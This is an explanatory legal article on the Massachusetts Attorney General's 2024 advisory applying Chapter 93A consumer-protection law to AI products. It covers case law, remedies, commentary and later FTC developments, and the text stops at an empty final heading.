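# The Massachusetts Attorney General's 2024 AI advisory and Chapter 93A consumer-protection law

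## What is the advisory, and how does Chapter 93A work?

On April 16, 2024, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell, the state's chief legal officer, issued a four-page advisory on how existing state law applies to artificial intelligence. Her office enforces Chapter 93A, the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in business. The *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection* deals mainly with that statute, with shorter passages on discrimination and data security. Campbell addressed it to developers, who build AI systems; suppliers, who sell or provide them; and users, including businesses that apply AI to their own customers.

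The advisory contains no new rules. Its central claim is that existing rules already apply to AI. In the view of the Attorney General's office, the novelty, complexity and "claimed inscrutability" of AI systems do not exempt their marketing, sale or use from Chapter 93A. The office's regulations define a "product" to include intangible goods and services, so they cover software on the same terms as physical goods and other services.

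The office acknowledged that AI has no settled definition and used the one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order defines AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives defined by humans and makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This includes generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, as well as a good deal of older software, such as models that score loan applicants.

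The law is the same for every product, but the office gave several reasons for writing about AI in particular. Businesses often use AI out of consumers' sight, and in so many settings that consumers cannot meaningfully opt out. Consumers also lack the skill and the opportunity to test whether a system is right for them or to challenge what it does. Sellers promise that their systems are accurate, fair and effective while calling them a "black box" whose workings they cannot fully explain. A seller who says both things does not know whether the product will perform as promised. The office added that AI has produced false and biased results, which matter most where someone's livelihood, reputation or finances are at stake, and that fraudsters use chatbots, deepfakes and cloned voices. It cited no studies or cases for these risks, so in a lawsuit it would still have to prove them for the product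 in question.

### The ban, and who interprets it

The name "Consumer Protection Act" is slightly misleading, because the chapter also covers disputes between businesses, as Thomas and Bunnell (2023) point out in *Mastering Massachusetts General Laws Chapter 93A*. The state legislature's own edition of the statute, *Chapter 93A* (Massachusetts General Court), has only eleven sections, and the others all depend on the second.

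Paragraph (a) of the General Court's *Section 2* prohibits "unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in any trade or commerce. Because an act or practice need only be unfair or deceptive, an unfair one can be unlawful even if it deceives no one. Under paragraph (b), judges interpreting the ban are to be guided by how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the federal courts interpret Section 5 of the FTC Act, the federal ban on the same kinds of conduct. Paragraph (c) allows the Attorney General to issue regulations interpreting the Massachusetts ban, as long as they do not conflict with those federal interpretations.

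Federal law constrains the Attorney General under paragraph (c) more than it constrains the courts under paragraph (b). The Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, has said that it must take guidance from federal law but need not follow it strictly. The Attorney General, however, has no power to issue a regulation that contradicts the federal interpretations. A change of view at the FTC can therefore affect Massachusetts law, especially her regulations.

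Chapter 93A is also limited to conduct in "trade or commerce." The state courts' model jury instruction, *Chapter 93A Consumer Protection* (2004), lists dealings that judges have held to fall outside that term, including an employer's conduct toward an employee. On that authority, a company that uses AI to manage its own staff has a good defense against a Chapter 93A claim from them, though other laws may apply.

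The legislature never defined "unfair" or "deceptive". To show that the terms are open-ended, the advisory cites the Supreme Judicial Court's *Nei v. Burley* (1983), quoting the phrase "flexible set of guidelines" and saying that the law should "grow and change with the times". Philip Nei and his co-plaintiff had bought a wet house lot in Carlisle and had to truck in fill before they could build a septic system. They sued the sellers and the broker, and lost on every count. The quoted language comes from the part of the opinion that denied them a jury trial. The "guidelines" are FTC and federal court interpretations, together with the Attorney General's regulations. Because the law relies on these sources, the court inferred that the legislature wanted the meaning of the two words to evolve. The office's quotation is fair, but the advisory makes it less clear that the flexibility in *Nei*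 is tied to those sources.

Another passage in *Nei*, which the office did not cite, is arguably more useful for AI. The broker had advertised the lot as tested and "ready to go", and had passed on accurate soil reports that only an expert could understand. The buyers had not argued that this violated Chapter 93A, so the court left the point open, but it said such conduct would raise "a serious question" under the statute, at least if the broker knew or should have known what the results meant. A supplier who markets an AI system as ready for use and gives the customer a table of technical test scores is in much the same position as such a broker.

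### "Deceptive" and "unfair"

The leading case on deception is the Supreme Judicial Court's *Aspinall v. Philip Morris* (2004). Smokers of Marlboro Lights alleged that the company had designed the cigarettes to score low on the FTC's smoking machine while giving most smokers as much tar and nicotine as regular cigarettes. They said it did this partly by placing microscopic ventilation holes around the filter. Philip Morris had labeled the packs "lowered tar and nicotine". The court voted four to three to let the smokers sue as a class. Under the test it stated, an advertisement is deceptive if it could mislead a reasonable consumer into doing something they would not otherwise have done, such as buying the product.

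Unlike in a fraud case, the plaintiff need not show that the seller meant to deceive or knew the claim was false, or that the plaintiff relied on it. A literally true statement can deceive if it leaves out something material. The plaintiff must still prove causation, and the dissenters raised a related objection. Some smokers had in fact received less tar, and the dissenters doubted that a class including those smokers had suffered a "similar injury".

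The extent of liability without knowledge is less clear than *Aspinall* alone would suggest. In *Nei* the broker escaped liability partly because nothing showed that he knew, or should have known, about the wetness he failed to mention. MCLE's *Chapter 93A Rights and Remedies* (2022), a practitioners' treatise, has one heading for defendants who are liable without knowing of the deception and another for those whose ignorance protects them. The National Law Review's *Mass. Superior Court Finds No Right to a Chapter 93A Jury Trial* (2024) reports that in August 2024 a trial judge, Kenneth Salinger, concluded in a dispute under section 11, which covers business plaintiffs, that honest mistakes and negligence do not trigger liability. A trial judge cannot overrule *Aspinall*, but an AI supplier that made an innocent error has some basis for arguing that it is not liable, especially if its fault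 was silence about a defect it had no reason to suspect.

Courts judge unfairness using a test from a 1975 case, *PMP Associates v. Globe Newspaper*. They ask whether the conduct falls within at least the "penumbra", or outer shadow, of some established concept of unfairness, whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it causes substantial injury. Conduct can be unfair under this test even if it is lawful. In *Hogan v. Riemer*, a lender called in a homeowner's whole debt and began foreclosure sixteen days after what it said was the due date of her first payment. The Appeals Court said a fact finder could find this unfair because it fell within the penumbra of the state's consumer credit law.

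In the leading modern case, the Attorney General sued a bank called Fremont over subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. The trial judge found that Fremont's lending had broken no federal or state law, as the law firm Goodwin (2008) reported, but he still restricted foreclosures on some of the loans. A state statute on predatory lending banned certain terms in "high-cost" loans. Fremont's loans did not meet that definition, but some had the same terms, and the judge held that they fell within the ban's penumbra and were "presumptively unfair". Fremont objected that he had invented a rule after the fact. In *Commonwealth v. Fremont* (2008), the Supreme Judicial Court held that he had applied no new standard. The case is probably the best precedent for the advisory's approach, since it allows a court to find a practice unfair before the legislature has banned it.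 It also gives businesses their main reason for unease, because they cannot look up in advance which practices fall within a statute's penumbra.

*Commonwealth v. Meta Platforms* (2026) involves both kinds of claim. The Attorney General alleges that Meta acted unfairly by designing Instagram to exploit young users' susceptibility to addiction, with features such as infinite scrolling and constant notifications. She also alleges that Meta acted deceptively by assuring the public that the platform was safe. The unfairness claim does not depend on anything Meta said about safety. On April 10, 2026, the Supreme Judicial Court allowed the case to proceed, but it decided only that a federal immunity for online services did not bar the claims. The Attorney General must still prove that Meta's conduct was unfair or deceptive.

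### What the Attorney General can do

A case usually begins with an investigation under section 6, which lets the Attorney General examine a company's records and summon people to testify. She may then accept an assurance of discontinuance under section 5 instead of suing. This is a written settlement, filed in court, in which the company agrees to stop the practice and often to pay money, usually without admitting fault.

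The Attorney General can sue under *Section 4* of Chapter 93A. She needs reason to believe that someone "is using or is about to use" an unlawful practice, so she can act before anyone has suffered harm. She must first give the target at least five days' notice and a chance to confer, unless she is seeking a temporary restraining order. The court can issue an injunction and order the defendant to return money or property it took from people through the practice.

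The court may impose civil penalties only if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the practice violated section 2. The maximum is $5,000 per violation, plus the state's reasonable costs of investigation and litigation, including attorneys' fees. The penalty for breaching an injunction is up to $10,000 per violation. These sums are small for a technology company unless there are many violations, and section 4 has no formula for counting them. If a court treated each of 1,000 sales as a separate violation of section 2, the maximum penalty would be $5 million.

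The condition also makes the advisory useful in practice, largely regardless of its legal status, because a company that now sells AI with the kinds of claims the office described will find it harder to argue that it could not have known. In the press release, which the National Consumer Law Center (2024) reproduced, Campbell called the advisory "an important notice" and said that "my office intends to enforce these laws accordingly".

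### Suits by consumers and businesses

*Section 9* of Chapter 93A lets consumers sue without waiting for the Attorney General. A consumer must first send the company a written demand describing the practice and the injury, then wait thirty days. A company that makes a reasonable offer in that time can limit the consumer's recovery to the amount offered. Otherwise, a consumer who wins gets actual damages or $25, whichever is greater. The court must double the award, and may triple it, if the violation was willful or knowing, or if the company refused in bad faith to settle. It must also award reasonable legal fees, however small the claim, except for fees incurred after the consumer rejected a reasonable offer.

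The $25 can add up because consumers can sue as a class, and the class in *Aspinall* was estimated to number in the hundreds of thousands. A plaintiff need not send the demand letter to a company that has no place of business or keeps no assets in Massachusetts, an exception that presumably covers many AI suppliers. Such a company can still protect itself by making a written offer promptly after it learns of the suit and, if the plaintiff rejects it, paying the sum into court.

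Businesses sue each other under section 11, which Thomas and Bunnell (2024) cover in the last part of their series. Courts can award double or treble damages under this section too. It doesn't require a demand letter, but a defendant can try to limit its exposure to single damages by attaching a reasonable offer to its answer to the complaint, as the property trade paper NEREJ explains. The National Law Review's *Massachusetts Appeals Court Affirms Treble Damages for Knowing Chapter 93A Violation* describes a case in which a seller knew that its lights were faulty, insisted that nothing was wrong and sent replacements that it knew were incompatible. The trial judge tripled the damages, and the Appeals Court agreed.

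### What binds, and what does not

The statute binds everyone who does business in the state. The Attorney General's regulations are also binding, and section 9 lets a consumer sue directly over a violation of one. But courts decide what a regulation covers and whether the Attorney General had the power to make it. In 1994 a federal judge asked the Supreme Judicial Court both questions about the regulation on warranties, which a company had invoked in a dispute with another business. In a 1999 Massachusetts Appeals Court case, defendants argued that regulation 3.05(1), on misleading representations, was out of date. It forbids statements with a "capacity or tendency" to deceive buyers, whereas since 1984 the FTC had asked whether a practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. The court in *Aspinall* later greatly weakened that argument by finding the state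 and federal tests the same in substance. The Attorney General's office cites 3.05(1) for two of the AI practices in the advisory.

The advisory ranks below both because it is Campbell's office's reading of the law, not a regulation. A court may find that reading persuasive or reject it. Lawyers at Sidley Austin, writing in Chambers' *Bridging Innovation and Accountability* (2026), describe the advisory as "not binding law" but an important guide to what regulators will pursue.

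In the advisory, the Attorney General's office states that the practices it lists "are" unfair and deceptive, but in its press release of the same day it says they "may be considered" so. The press release is closer to how a court would approach the matter, since the court in *Aspinall* called whether conduct is deceptive "initially a question of fact".

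## Which AI practices does the advisory call unfair or deceptive, and on what basis?

In the advisory, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office lists six AI practices that it regards as unfair or deceptive, and cites a regulation for each. Three involve misleading someone. Two others, supplying a defective system and breaching a warranty, can involve nothing more than poor performance. The last is breaking some other protective law, so what counts depends on that law. The office said the list was not exhaustive and that it expected to amend or expand it.

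| Practice | Regulation cited | Is a misleading claim necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| False advertising of quality, value or usability | 3.02(2) | Yes |
| Supplying a defective, unusable or impractical system | 3.02(4)(d) | No |
| Misrepresenting reliability, manner of performance, safety or condition | 3.05(1) | Yes, but an untested claim may be enough |
| Breach of warranty | 3.01 and 3.08(2) | No |
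| Deceptive audio or video of a person | 3.05(1) | Yes, and made for a particular purpose |
| Breach of other protective laws | 3.16(3) and (4) | Depends on the other law |

These regulations, in the Attorney General's Office's *940 CMR 3.00* (2014), deal at length with layaway plans, door-to-door selling and repair shops. Some of the provisions fit AI much better than others.

### False advertising

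Regulation 3.02(2) forbids advertisements that create a false impression of a product's quality, value or usability, among other things. The Attorney General's office gives the example of a supplier that claims an AI system has a function it lacks. The office would have to produce the advertisement and show that the impression was false. Correcting the claim later, such as at a product demonstration, is no defense, because the regulation makes it illegal to get the first contact with a buyer through deception.

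The regulation's definition of an advertisement is a problem for cases about software because it lists media including newspapers, catalogs, television, direct mail and window displays, but not websites, app stores or email. A supplier that advertises only online could argue that the rule does not apply to it. This argument would probably not help much, since regulation 3.05(1), on misrepresentation, covers claims made "by any means".

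### Defective or impractical systems

The office's citation for supplying a defective system is the weakest on the list. Regulation 3.02(4) covers bait and switch, in which a seller takes an order for an advertised product and then tries to get out of the sale to sell the customer something else. Under paragraph (d), delivering a defective, unusable or impractical product is only evidence that the original sale was not in good faith. A supplier that delivers a defective AI system without planning to switch the customer to another product does not violate this rule.

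The office also relied on *American Shooting Sports Council, Inc. v. Attorney General* (Greaney, 1999), a case about handguns. In 1997 the Attorney General issued regulations under Chapter 93A that restricted the sale of handguns with, for example, inferior materials or no childproofing. A trial judge blocked the disputed rules, reasoning that the statute was mainly about marketing and economic harm. The Supreme Judicial Court disagreed. Greaney wrote for the court that a sale can be unfair or deceptive if the product is unsafe in ordinary use or performs in a way that buyers of such products would not expect. His example was a power lawnmower that blows up or cannot cut grass.

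This decision is better support than the regulation, but it does not quite establish the office's reading that suppliers must ensure an AI system "performs as intended". The court's test was what buyers reasonably expect, which may be more or less than the supplier intended. That helps the Attorney General in some cases, because buyers of AI systems often cannot see the systems' errors, and the court thought a sale especially unfair when the average user could not detect the fault. But people who use chatbots may well expect them to get some facts wrong. The court also referred to "adequate disclosures or warnings", so a supplier that publishes realistic error rates should be safer than one that doesn't.

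The case was about the Attorney General's power to make regulations, and the court set limits on it, including that the Attorney General may not restrict a lawful product merely because people would be better off without it. The court let some of the handgun rules take effect and sent the others back to the trial court. The *Enforcement Notice* records that the Attorney General's Office adopted the rules after public notice and hearings. The handgun rules were far more specific than anything in the advisory. A dealer could sell a gun made of otherwise forbidden materials if, among other conditions, three new examples of the model each fired 600 rounds with no more than six malfunctions. The advisory gives AI suppliers no comparable test, so the Attorney General would have to prove in each case what buyers expected and how far the system fell short.

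### Misrepresentation

Regulation 3.05(1) is probably the most useful of these rules against AI companies. It forbids any claim about a product that could deceive buyers in a material respect, whether directly, by implication or by leaving out relevant information.

One of the office's examples is a claim that a system is fully automated when people do some or all of the work. The claim is false even if the results are good, so the dispute would be about whether it mattered to buyers. It often would, because customers may not want strangers reading their documents, and a business that expects software to handle ten times the volume will care if the supplier has to hire ten times the staff.

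The office's other examples are "untested and unverified" claims, including claims that an AI system is as accurate as a human, more capable than a human at some function, or better than products without AI. The office also listed claims that a system is free from bias, is not susceptible to malicious use, or complies with state and federal law.

In the view of the Attorney General's office, a supplier that claims its system is "free from bias" without ever testing it for bias has misrepresented the product, even though nobody may know whether the claim is true. The reasoning is presumably that a factual claim implies some basis for making it. The FTC has long taken that view of advertising, and Massachusetts courts look to the FTC for guidance. A neighboring provision on prices, 3.04, requires sellers to base claims about savings on facts they can prove. Regulation 3.05(1) does not state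 such a requirement, so the Attorney General would have to rely on the words "by implication".

Two law firms describe this part of the advisory differently. Manatt's *Massachusetts Attorney General Issues Advisory on Artificial Intelligence* says it covers "unsubstantiated claims", while Frankfurt Kurnit summarizes it as "falsely claiming" that an AI system is as accurate as people are. The Attorney General's wording supports Manatt's description. A company that followed Frankfurt Kurnit's narrower summary might think it safe to make a claim it had never checked.

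The office did not cite regulation 3.16(2), which prohibits withholding any fact that might have led the buyer to decide against the deal. That regulation would be a more direct basis for a charge against a supplier that tested its system, found a high error rate and did not tell the buyer.

### Breach of warranty

A company can breach a warranty without lying or being careless. Regulation 3.08(2) makes it unfair and deceptive to fail to fulfill an obligation under a warranty, and 3.01 describes the warranties the law implies even when the seller has promised nothing. Goods must be fit for their ordinary purposes. If the seller has reason to know the buyer needs them for a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgment, they must also be fit for that purpose. The office's summary omits the buyer's reliance, but the Attorney General would have to prove it. The office's example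 is an AI system that is "not robust enough" to work properly in the real world as compared with a testing environment.

The rule also weakens disclaimers, because wording that limits a warranty does not limit a seller's liability for failing to perform under it. A consumer app's terms of service may therefore protect the company behind it less than intended.

The office cited *Maillet v. ATF-Davidson* (1990) for the principle that breach of warranty generally violates Chapter 93A. Gribouski and Tracey (2022) explain in *Bases for Liability Under Chapter 93A* that an employee injured by a printing press sued its manufacturer, and a jury found negligence and a breach of implied warranty. The Supreme Judicial Court upheld liability under Chapter 93A, although the injury was physical and the employee had no contract with the manufacturer. The court likewise held in *Steven C. Jacobs vs. Yamaha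 Motor Corporation, U.S.A* (1995) that a manufacturer of consumer goods can be liable to the consumer who buys them. An AI developer could face a similar argument over a consumer product that another company sells.

The warranty rule is much less useful to business customers. *Knapp Shoes, Inc. v. Sylvania Shoe Manufacturing Corp* (Greaney, 1994) answered a question from a federal judge by holding that the rule does not apply when one business sues another under section 11. Sylvania had made shoes for Knapp to resell, and the soles came off some of them. About 3 percent of the shoes were defective, while Knapp's evidence was that the industry accepted 1 percent. Sylvania had breached an implied warranty, but it had tried hard and in good faith to fix the problem. The court noted that the Attorney General wrote the regulation in 1971, a year before section 11 was added, and concluded that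 it protects only consumers. A breach of warranty between businesses can still violate Chapter 93A, but the customer has to show that it was unfair or deceptive under general principles.

The office did not mention *Knapp*, though many AI systems are sold to businesses. The court did not decide whether the Attorney General could use the regulation when she sues on behalf of business customers, but its reasoning suggests that she could not. An advisory cannot extend the regulation to businesses, but Justice O'Connor wrote in a separate opinion that the Attorney General had the power to issue a new regulation covering them.

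The shoe case also points to a difficulty in consumer suits. Whether goods are good enough depends partly on what the trade accepts, and the court had evidence of an accepted defect rate for shoes. Many AI products have no such figure, so the parties would have to argue about what it should be. A supplier might also object that an online service is not "goods", the word the regulation uses when it describes implied warranties. The office also applied this item to businesses that "use" an unfit AI system, as well as to those that sell one. That seems a stretch when the consumer has not bought the system, since a lender that scores applicants with a faulty model, for example, has not given them a warranty on it.

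### Deepfakes and cloned voices

The advisory's item on faked audio and video covers only misrepresenting the audio or video content of a person to deceive someone into a business transaction, or into supplying personal information as if to a trusted business partner. An example is a fraudster who clones a bank employee's voice and asks a customer for her account number. The item does not cover someone who fabricates a video of a political candidate, or a nude image of a classmate to humiliate her. It also does not cover a caller who imitates a grandchild's voice and begs for bail money, because that is not a business transaction. Other laws may apply in these cases.

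Regulation 3.05(1) is an awkward basis even for the bank fraud, because it covers claims "concerning a product" that could deceive buyers, and this fraudster isn't selling anything. The Attorney General would do better to rely directly on section 2 of Chapter 93A, though she would still have to show that the fraud took place in trade or commerce.

Companies that make voice-cloning software can object that deceiving people is not their purpose. The office anticipated this objection in a footnote quoting a 2023 FTC blog post by Michael Atleson, which says the federal ban can apply to people who make or sell a tool "effectively designed to deceive", "even if that's not its intended or sole purpose". That standard is broader than the advisory's item, and the office did not explain how the two relate.

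### Breaches of other laws

The last item could be the broadest. The office quoted regulation 3.16(3), under which a business violates Chapter 93A if it breaks a state law meant to protect the public's "health, safety or welfare". But the office left out the end of the sentence, which also requires the law to be intended to protect the state's consumers.

*Klairmont v. Gainsboro Rest., Inc* (Botsford, 2013) limited the rule further. A college student died after falling down an unlit staircase that a Boston bar had concealed behind vinyl strips. The owners had knowingly violated the building code for more than twenty years. The trial judge called the violations unfair and deceptive "per se", or automatically, but Botsford, writing for the Supreme Judicial Court, said this misstated the law. Breaking a protective law violates Chapter 93A only if the conduct is itself unfair or deceptive and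 occurs in trade or commerce. Negligence alone is not enough. The court expected very few building code violations to qualify, but these did because the owners had knowingly endangered customers to avoid the expense of repairs.

Manatt pointed out this limit in a footnote to its summary, but the Attorney General's office did not mention it. The limit matters for AI companies because a supplier that overlooks a safety rule by mistake has a defense under Chapter 93A, though perhaps not under the rule itself. If the supplier knows its system breaks the rule and keeps selling it because a fix would be expensive, it looks much more like the owners of the bar.

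**Data security.** Chapter 93H and its regulations require companies to safeguard personal information and report breaches. The Attorney General does not need regulation 3.16(3) to enforce these requirements, because section 6 of Chapter 93H lets her sue under section 4 of Chapter 93A to remedy violations. She can therefore seek an order without first proving that poor security was unfair. To get civil penalties, though, she probably has to prove a violation of section 2 of Chapter 93A, since section 4 ties the penalties to it.

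According to the Attorney General's office, the state's anti-discrimination law, Chapter 151B, forbids AI systems that rely on discriminatory inputs and produce discriminatory results. This includes unintentionally disadvantaging a protected group, known as disparate impact. The office said a breach "may" also violate Chapter 93A through regulation 3.16(3), so the limits in *Klairmont* apply. Because employment disputes generally fall outside trade or commerce, biased hiring software may violate only Chapter 151B.

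Discrimination can also be unfair without that regulation. Gribouski and Tracey describe *Ellis v. Safety Insurance* (1996), in which the Appeals Court allowed a Chapter 93A claim over racial harassment during an insurer's claim investigation. But that case involved openly racist words and conduct, and a pricing model with an unintended bias would be harder to call immoral or oppressive.

Under Regulation 3.16(4), breaking the FTC Act, the federal Consumer Credit Protection Act or certain other federal consumer laws also violates Chapter 93A. The Attorney General's office noted the FTC's position that misleading claims about what an AI system can do violate the FTC Act. It also cited an FTC rule against impersonating governments and businesses, which would cover using AI to impersonate a bank employee.

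The office cited the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give accurate and specific reasons, even if an AI model made the decision. "The model scored you too low" would presumably not meet this requirement. The office described enforcing the act directly, as state attorneys general can do with some federal consumer laws. Chapter 93A also provides a way to enforce it, because regulation 3.16(4) names the Consumer Credit Protection Act, which includes the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

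### An invented example

Suppose a vendor sells a symptom-checking app to 400 consumers in Massachusetts. It claims in its advertising that the app is "as accurate as a doctor", but it has tested the app only on in-house data.

The misrepresentation item fits best, since the office specifically listed untested claims of human-level accuracy. The vendor would reply that it did test the app. A court would then ask what the tests measured. If they never compared the app with doctors on the same cases, they cannot support the slogan. If they did, and the app matched the doctors, the Attorney General would have to argue that the in-house cases were too unlike real patients to verify the claim. Either way, she would not need to show that the app had harmed a patient.

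To prove false advertising, she would have to show that the app was less accurate than doctors, which might mean commissioning a study. She would also need evidence of poor performance to show that the app was defective or in breach of warranty. The warranty claim would be the stronger of these two. Under regulation 3.01, a factual statement about goods that becomes part of the bargain is an express warranty, even if the seller never uses the word "guarantee". The slogan is such a statement. *Knapp* does not prevent the claim because the buyers are consumers, although the vendor could still argue that an app is a service.

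The audio and video item is irrelevant unless the vendor did something like fake a real doctor's endorsement. These facts show no violation of another state law, though Chapter 93H would apply to careless handling of customers' card numbers. If the slogan is deceptive, it probably also violates the FTC Act, and therefore regulation 3.16(4), but that adds little to the case.

If a court counted each sale as one violation and found that the vendor knew or should have known the slogan was unlawful, the maximum civil penalty would be $5,000 for each of the 400 sales, or $2 million. The maximum would be the same if the vendor had violated three of the items instead of one, because the court would still be counting sales.

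Consumers who sued for themselves might recover much less. At the statutory minimum of $25 each, all 400 would get $10,000 in total before any doubling or tripling. They would also have to show an actual injury, because the Supreme Judicial Court held in *Bellermann v. Fitchburg Gas* (2016) that potential harm is not enough, as Gribouski and Tracey note. But a buyer who stayed home because the app misdiagnosed her appendicitis as indigestion could claim for the physical injury, as the press operator did in *Maillet*.

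## How have businesses and commentators read it, and could federal policy weaken it?

Most law firms presented the advisory to their clients as a warning, and some stressed that it was the first of its kind. Three days after the advisory, Orrick's lawyers wrote in *Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2024) that no state attorney general had given businesses such guidance before, and predicted that others would follow. Pierce Atwood's *Massachusetts Attorney General Clarifies Position on Artificial Intelligence* also describes Campbell as the first. Campbell made the same claim on GBH radio the day after the advisory. She said that Massachusetts law treats fraud by a person and fraud by "a system" the same way, and that no other state had made that "crystal clear".

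*Massachusetts Issues Advisory Opinion*, by Taylor, Stawasz and colleagues, names five other attorneys general, including those of California and Florida, who had already announced an increased focus on AI. Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin wrote in *Massachusetts AG Says Consumer Protection, Civil Rights, and Data Privacy Laws Apply*, published in the National Law Review, that there was "not much surprising here" because Campbell had covered many of the same issues as President Biden's executive order and the FTC's guidance. They still thought it helpful that she had spelled out which state laws apply.

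The press release, which the National Consumer Law Center reproduced, included statements from supporters. Shennan Kavanagh, the center's director of litigation, called AI models "a black box for consumers" that stands between them and housing, credit and public benefits. Todd Kaplan of Greater Boston Legal Services said that AI-assisted decisions often misjudge whether his organization's clients would be reliable borrowers or tenants. Jim Rooney, head of the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce, welcomed guidance that would let businesses follow the law "in a predictable fashion". Since the Attorney General's office chose these statements, they are poor evidence of general opinion, but a business group's willingness to join in is notable.

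### What the firms advise

The law firm Pierce Atwood gave the most detailed advice, telling businesses to find out how their vendors use AI and what data they collect, to keep testing systems for quality and bias, and to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI assistant. It also suggested updating contracts to say who bears liability. A contract can settle which company ultimately pays, but it does not stop the Attorney General from suing either one. Testing is probably the most valuable precaution under Chapter 93A, because the Attorney General's office regards some untested claims as misrepresentations in themselves.

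Taylor and colleagues at Troutman Pepper wrote for private equity firms, which might use AI to choose investments in a way that disadvantages a protected group, or might own a company that breaks the law with AI. They advised investors to examine how a company uses AI before buying it. To show that owners can be liable, they cited a $25 million settlement from 2021 over a private equity firm's alleged oversight of a company it owned. But that case was about false claims for unlicensed and unsupervised patient care, and former executives of the mental health center involved also paid. The case gives owners reason to be careful about businesses they help to run, but it is weak support for the idea that merely owning a company with a faulty chatbot creates liability.

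Sidley Austin's lawyers, writing in Chambers in May 2026 with two more years of the office's work to draw on, still treated the advisory as a guide to enforcement. They inferred that the office is especially focused on companies that overstate what their AI can do. They also said the office favors formal governance programs with internal controls, regular risk assessments and named people responsible for oversight, though no AI-specific Massachusetts law expressly requires such a program.

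### Where the advisory is vague

The firms mostly summarized the advisory without criticizing it, but a company trying to follow it would run into several difficulties.

The Attorney General's office gives the example of a system that is "not robust enough" in the real world compared with a testing environment. The advisory sets no threshold for this, so Orrick's lawyers passed the example on without one. Suppose a system is right 97 percent of the time in testing and 91 percent of the time in customers' hands. The supplier cannot tell from the advisory whether it has broken the law. The best reply is that no single figure could suit both a music recommender and a tool that reads X-rays, and that warranty law has always used open standards, such as fitness for ordinary purposes. The comparison with testing also gives the supplier something to measure. If it used the 97 percent figure to sell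 the system, the drop is a problem even if 91 percent would be respectable for that kind of product. This reply gives less guidance to a supplier that never quoted a figure.

The office also addressed developers, suppliers and users together, without saying who is responsible for what. If a bank adapts a vendor's loan-scoring model using its own records and the result unfairly rejects some applicants, the vendor can blame the records and the bank can blame the model. H94, a bill in the Massachusetts legislature, would give developers and deployers separate duties. As Sidley's lawyers describe it, developers of high-risk systems would have to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, document their systems and disclose certain known risks to the companies that deploy them. Those companies would have to manage the risks, assess the system's impact each year and tell consumers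 when AI materially influences a decision.

Without such a law, Chapter 93A would most naturally make each business responsible for its own conduct. The vendor would be responsible for what it told the bank, and the bank for how it treated the applicants. Massachusetts Justice Brian Davis took a similar approach in February 2024 when he sanctioned attorneys who had filed false AI-generated information without checking it, according to News From The States' *As state leans in on artificial intelligence*. He did not have to decide whether the software was defective. Dividing responsibility this way works less well when neither company said anything false or was careless, and the harm came from the combination of model and data.

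Finally, the duty to ensure that a system "performs as intended" is hard to apply to a language model, which can work as designed and still produce some false statements. Sidley's lawyers phrase the duty as ensuring that a system "performs reasonably as expected", which is closer to the test in the handgun decision. Under that test, a supplier can more easily defend occasional errors if it has disclosed them and users can check for them.

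### The federal documents that the office cited

Sheppard Mullin's lawyers found the advisory unsurprising because it resembled federal policy, but federal policy has since changed. President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025. The revocation did little to weaken the advisory because the Attorney General's office had taken only a definition of AI from the order, and the order had copied that definition from a federal statute that is still in force.

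The change at the FTC is more important. The office quoted an FTC staff blog post on the liability of companies that make tools for deception. Such posts do not bind anyone, and the FTC has since rejected a similar theory in a case. In 2024 it reached a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He argued that the FTC was stretching its authority by punishing a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson later became chair, and in December 2025 the FTC canceled the Rytr order. If Campbell sued a voice-cloning company, the company would surely cite that decision.

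The office also cited Circular 2023-03, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance on explaining credit denials. The advisory does not depend on the circular, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires lenders to give reasons. If the bureau withdrew the circular, though, lenders might have more room to argue about how specific those reasons must be.

### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

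A more direct federal challenge to state AI policy began with Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025. It directed the FTC to explain when the FTC Act displaces state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that the order gave the FTC 90 days. The FTC published a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, more than six months after the order.

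The FTC's theory is that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best output they can. Consumers therefore expect a system to pursue the objectives they give it, and a company that secretly trains the system to pursue a different objective may be deceiving them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the FTC's example of a company that trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

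According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), steering an AI system contrary to consumers' expectations may be deceptive even when a company does it to comply with state law. A company may be able to avoid deception by telling users that its model has other priorities. But Arnold & Porter's lawyers say a disclosure in the terms of service may not be enough, because the disclosure has to change what people actually expect.

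The FTC's main example was Colorado's AI law, which it fears could push developers to alter outputs so that they do not disadvantage protected groups. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that federal law "impliedly" preempts such a law wherever the two conflict. Federal law preempts state law when it displaces it, and preemption is implied when a court infers it from a conflict between the two. The FTC had to rely on implied preemption because the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) pointed out that no court had ruled on the theory.

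The FTC took a more lenient view of ordinary mistakes. It said that false outputs, or "hallucinations", do not "in and of themselves" raise issues under Section 5 if they result from the limits of the technology. A company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they occur.

At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted it since. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes policy statements as the least binding of the FTC's tools and says this one carries even less weight because it is only a proposal.

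### What the proposal could change in Massachusetts

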